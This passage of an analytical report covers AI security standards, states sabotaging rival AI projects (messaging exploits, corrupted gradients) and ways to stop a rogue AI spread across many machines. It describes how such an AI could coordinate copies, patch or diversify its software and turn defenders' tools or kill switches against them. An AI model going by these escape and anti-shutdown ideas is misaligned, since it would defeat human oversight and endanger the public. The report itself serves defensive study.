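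The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to turn the top level into requirements. It mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. Their task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements name security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this doesn't imply their endorsement. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues for a national effort to reach SL5.

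Standards bodies have moved more slowly. NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, and names model weights among the things to protect. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, and so far NIST has released a concept paper and an annotated outline for one of them, predictive AI. The overlays got their current name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". RAND also offers a more tailored approach. In its *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), an operator answers questions about its system and receives suitable controls. That suits a small company with one inference server better than a security level designed around the theft of a frontier model.

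## Using these weaknesses to stop an AI system

Someone who wants to stop an AI system could exploit the same flaws that defenders try to remove. A government could use them to sabotage a rival's AI project or to attack an AI running outside human control on many machines. In both cases, success depends on whether the attacker can find and reach a flaw, and on how quickly the system recovers.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

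In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the racing state loses control of its AI, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that no other country can resist. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it is finished. Once all sides understand that rivals will do this, none can expect to win such a race, so they have less reason to start one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

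They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace messages, spying on their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly degrading a training run, making GPUs fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or power plants |
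| Wider conflict | Attacks on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

Software flaws matter most in the first three steps. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a zero-day exploit for the messaging service Slack or for the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They suggest that states also prepare attacks that corrupt training data, weights or gradients. Training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, so the victim might blame bad luck. They hope such attacks would make missile strikes unnecessary.

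### How long sabotage would delay a project

A capable state could probably get into many training clusters. PyTorch's distributed features run code sent by anyone who can connect to them. If the cluster uses plain gradient averaging, one altered worker can distort every copy of the model.

The length of the delay is harder to predict. If an attack crashes a training run that saves a checkpoint every hour, the operator loses at most an hour of computing, plus the time needed to remove the intruder and restart. Corruption that goes unnoticed sets the operator back further. If it starts on day 30 and engineers notice on day 60, they lose 30 days of work, provided they still have a clean checkpoint from day 30. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. On that estimate, a one-month delay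 would not have closed the gap. A second attack would have been harder because the operator would have been looking for it.

A state can also rebuild a damaged data centre or move the training elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He identifies three reasons and expects AI to affect all of them, though not equally.

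### When a threat of sabotage is believable

A simple calculation shows what the deterrent depends on. Suppose a state believes that a rival's project will cause it a loss *L* with probability *p*. Sabotage would prevent the loss with probability *q*, but would bring retaliation that costs *C*. Sabotage is then worthwhile if

$$p\,q\,L>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{qL}.$$

If the threat would cause a loss of 100 units and retaliation a loss of 20, a state whose sabotage works 80% of the time should act once it is more than 25% sure of the threat. If sabotage works 40% of the time, the state should wait until it is more than 50% sure. If sabotage works less than 20% of the time, it is never worthwhile, even if the threat is certain. These numbers are invented, but the published objections concern the same quantities.

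The probability *p* is hard to estimate because states can't see each other's progress clearly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are visible but unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that cost much less to develop than comparable American models, and senior US officials said they were surprised. A state could also overestimate a rival's progress and attack when the rival was only buying chips for a national cloud service. If both sides know that suspicion alone can trigger an attack, each has a reason to attack first.

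Even with perfect information, the two sides would need to agree on what justifies sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney ask which step in AI progress would justify it, since AI improves gradually and no single step is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A commenter on their article defends the MAIM proposal and suggests drawing the red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The commenter predicts that this would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. This red line is clearer than a limit on a model's abilities, but automation can also grow gradually, so a rival would still have to decide when it was complete.

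The cost *C* could be enormous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, so the United States might treat their threat as a bluff. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce this danger by having states explain the steps of the ladder to one another in advance and allow inspections. They suggest that an AI could eventually inspect each site and report only whether it follows the rules, so that no human inspector learns the site's secrets.

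*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that mutual sabotage doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Nuclear deterrence comes close to one because a first strike would lead to the attacker's own destruction. But covert sabotage may have very little downside for the attacker, so each side could be tempted to sabotage the other all the time, whether or not anyone is racing.

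Analysts also disagree about whether such threats are legitimate. RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the proposal. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* quotes the RAND authors' description of the threats as "unilateral and coercive" and replies that the real coercion is the bid for total dominance, while sabotage is self-defence. This argument holds only if the rival really is making such a bid, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

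Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), avoids the problem by recommending a more resilient AI ecosystem and preparations to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than attempts to control the pace of AI.

None of these objections shows that states will refrain from sabotage. They do weaken the claim that fear of sabotage would keep the peace.

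### RAND's options against an uncontrolled AI

A state that sabotages a rival's project knows who owns the machines and can threaten or bargain with them. An AI outside human control might be running on thousands of machines whose owners don't know it is there. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines how the United States could respond to such an AI on its own and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world or is about to, and that officials have concluded it is an imminent and catastrophic danger. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre.

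Two of his three options would disrupt much of modern life. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike. The other is to shut down the internet, which has more than 1,000 exchange points and no central switch. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

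The third option is tool AI, meaning narrow AI programs with little or no freedom to set their own course. Vermeer describes two kinds:

| | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use up the computing power that the uncontrolled AI needs | Find the AI on each machine and remove it |
| Way in | Advanced hacking abilities | Advanced hacking abilities |
| Other needs | The ability to change itself and adapt to new machines | The ability to defeat an adaptable opponent |
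| Human control | A kill switch, if possible | Essential |

Both programs would need hacking abilities that exploit software flaws, because they would have to enter machines without the owner's help. Vermeer considers this requirement realistic, because an AI that had spread so far would presumably have such abilities already, so people could build them too. He is less sure about the rest. A hunter/killer AI may need as much independence as its target to win, and people might then lose control of it as well. Its main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres, while the uncontrolled AI might have to gather computing power from many different devices.

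Vermeer thinks tool AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it "highly speculative". He considers an internet shutdown unlikely to work fully and the nuclear option probably not viable. He suggests combining the options, with tool AI first and an internet shutdown afterwards. The order matters because tools that spread over the internet can't reach new machines once it is down.

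### What the AI would still depend on

Exploiting software flaws might stop an AI system because an AI can't run without ordinary software: an operating system, GPU drivers, an inference server or something similar, and the libraries beneath them. A system with hundreds of such packages very probably contains at least one serious flaw.

A large AI model also needs a lot of hardware. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 GB at two bytes each, so holding them in memory requires at least eleven 80 GB GPUs. A typical malicious program takes up a few megabytes. Compressed versions of small models need only about 4 GB, but they are usually much less capable. A large model can therefore run on far fewer machines than a computer worm can, and the owners of those machines are more likely to notice it.

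Copies of an AI system that work together need secure messages, a way to make joint decisions and a shared record of what each has learned. A central controller is the simplest way to provide these, but if defenders find and disconnect it, the other copies stop receiving commands. Copies that message one another directly have no single point of failure, but updates reach them more slowly, and without coordination they can interfere with one another's work. In either arrangement, each copy has to process data from elsewhere, and the programs that do this are a good place for defenders to look for flaws.

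The messages could also show defenders which software the copies use, just as readable traffic in an ordinary cluster helps an attacker.

### Reaching every copy

An attack on this software can succeed only if the software has a flaw, defenders find it in time, they can reach it, and the exploit works at every site. The first condition is the easiest to meet. AI models have made finding a flaw in time more realistic, at least for public software, because a thousand agents can search the same program at once. If the AI has written its own software, defenders would first need to obtain a copy.

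Reaching the flaw is harder. A mistake in a video decoder is useless to defenders if the AI never opens a video from outside. If the AI's copies check who is sending a message, defenders need either a flaw in that check or a valid key. They could get a key by capturing one machine, as an attacker inside an ordinary cluster can read the secrets stored there.

The last condition is probably the most demanding. Suppose an exploit disables each copy with probability *s*, independently of the others. The chance that none of *N* copies survives is

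$$P(\text{no survivors})=s^{N}.$$

| Chance of disabling each copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Assuming independence is pessimistic if all copies run identical software, because an exploit that works on one would then probably work on nearly all of them. ShadowMQ was a similar case, in which copied code exposed several inference servers to the same mistake. The result depends heavily on how similar the copies are, which defenders may not know.

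Survivors matter because they can spread again. If the number of copies grows by a factor *g* each day and defenders then remove a share *d* of them, the next day's number is

$$N_{t+1}=g\,(1-d)\,N_t .$$

If the copies double every day, defenders have to remove more than half of them daily to reduce their number. Removing 60% a day would cut 1,000 copies to fewer than one in about 31 days, but at 40% the number would still grow by a fifth each day. Daily doubling couldn't last long for a large model, though, since 1,000 copies with eleven GPUs each would already occupy 11,000 GPUs.

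Because the AI needs hardware, defenders can disrupt it without any exploit. Cloud providers can close the accounts it uses, payment services can block its payments, and network operators can cut its connections. Defenders can also act earlier by guarding model weights, fixing flaws in likely targets, setting up decoy machines to attract and reveal hostile agents, and sharing reports of unusual behaviour. Most of these measures are at an early stage against autonomous agents, so defenders would have to combine several and expect some to fail.

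### Repairs, variety and flaws in the tools

An AI that can find flaws can also look for them in its own software. It might fix them, replace a vulnerable program or run different software at different sites. Any of these would lower the chance that one exploit works at every site.

Repair is not easy for AI systems either. The two simple agents that tried to patch the flaws from DARPA's final correctly patched only about half of them, though newer models probably do better. An AI that replaces well-tested software with its own may also introduce new mistakes, and running many different programs gives it more software to maintain.

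The tools that defenders send are also software, so they can have flaws of their own. A hunter/killer AI has to read files and messages on machines that its opponent controls, and that data could trigger a flaw. Attackers can exploit ordinary security software too, as the LiteLLM attackers apparently did when they got in through the Trivy scanner. An uncontrolled AI that took over a hunter/killer program might gain its exploits and the computing power that a government had set aside for it. Vermeer similarly worries that the AI might discover the digital vermin's kill switch and use it against them.

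Exploiting flaws therefore looks most promising against an AI that has spread only recently, runs nearly identical copies of public software and needs large GPUs. It looks much less promising against one that has had months to change its software. Vermeer deliberately considers the most extreme cases, in which the AI is likely to be best able to defend itself.

### Harm to bystanders and mistaken attribution

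Software that spreads by itself rarely stays where its makers intend. The Morris worm of 1988 infected thousands of computers within a day, about a tenth of those then on the internet. Digital vermin would deliberately use up computing power, and many of the affected machines could belong to hospitals, banks or utilities. Vermeer treats the kill switch as optional because stopping the AI might matter more than recovering afterwards. That may be reasonable if human survival is at stake, but without a kill switch a false alarm would do much more damage.

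Sabotage between states would also harm others. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities so that a physical attack would not endanger a city. But distance would not protect people who use an AI service in that data centre, or nearby towns that share its power plant. An exploit for a common library could also spread beyond its target and work against anyone who uses that library.

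Attribution is a problem at every stage. The operator of a failed training run may not know whether the cause was a bug, a broken GPU or sabotage by a foreign agency. Hendrycks and colleagues see this uncertainty as an advantage of covert sabotage, since it limits the diplomatic damage. The uncertainty also weakens deterrence, because an attack that nobody recognises can't serve as a warning, and a rival may be blamed for an ordinary failure.

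Before acting against an uncontrolled AI, officials would have to establish that no state was behind its actions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In a real crisis, officials might not know at first that AI agents were responsible, and they might retaliate against the wrong country. Even if they correctly identified the AI as the attacker, using American tools to break into machines in China or Russia could look like an American attack. Vermeer therefore strongly emphasizes planning with other governments before a crisis.

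### Keeping flaws or fixing them

Both proposals give governments a new reason to keep flaws secret, because an exploit stops working once the target installs a fix. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for states to prepare cyberattacks on AI data centres to support deterrence, and for AI developers to fix known vulnerabilities to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A state can follow both recommendations only by withholding some flaws from its own developers. If American and Chinese laboratories both train with PyTorch, an agency that keeps a PyTorch flaw secret to use against the other country's laboratories leaves its own country's laboratories exposed as well.

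Keeping flaws secret makes even less sense as a precaution against an uncontrolled AI. Such an AI would need flaws to enter new machines, and it might find the same ones the government is saving. Secrecy then helps defenders only if the AI doesn't notice the flaw in its own software, and it leaves every other machine with that flaw vulnerable. Publishing a fix protects those machines, though it may also protect the AI if it installs the update. Publishing is probably worth that risk before any such AI exists, since the fix also helps against ordinary attackers. During a crisis, defenders might have a better reason to use a newly found flaw for a few days before reporting it.

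An agreed way of stopping an AI system would reduce the need for secret flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues mention off-switches controlled jointly by several states as one way to make deterrence more stable. Developers can also build shutdown mechanisms into their own agents. But a switch that works over a network adds to the attack surface, because a criminal or a hostile state could try to use it. Data centre staff can cut the power by hand without that risk, if somebody knows which data centre the AI is using and its owner cooperates.
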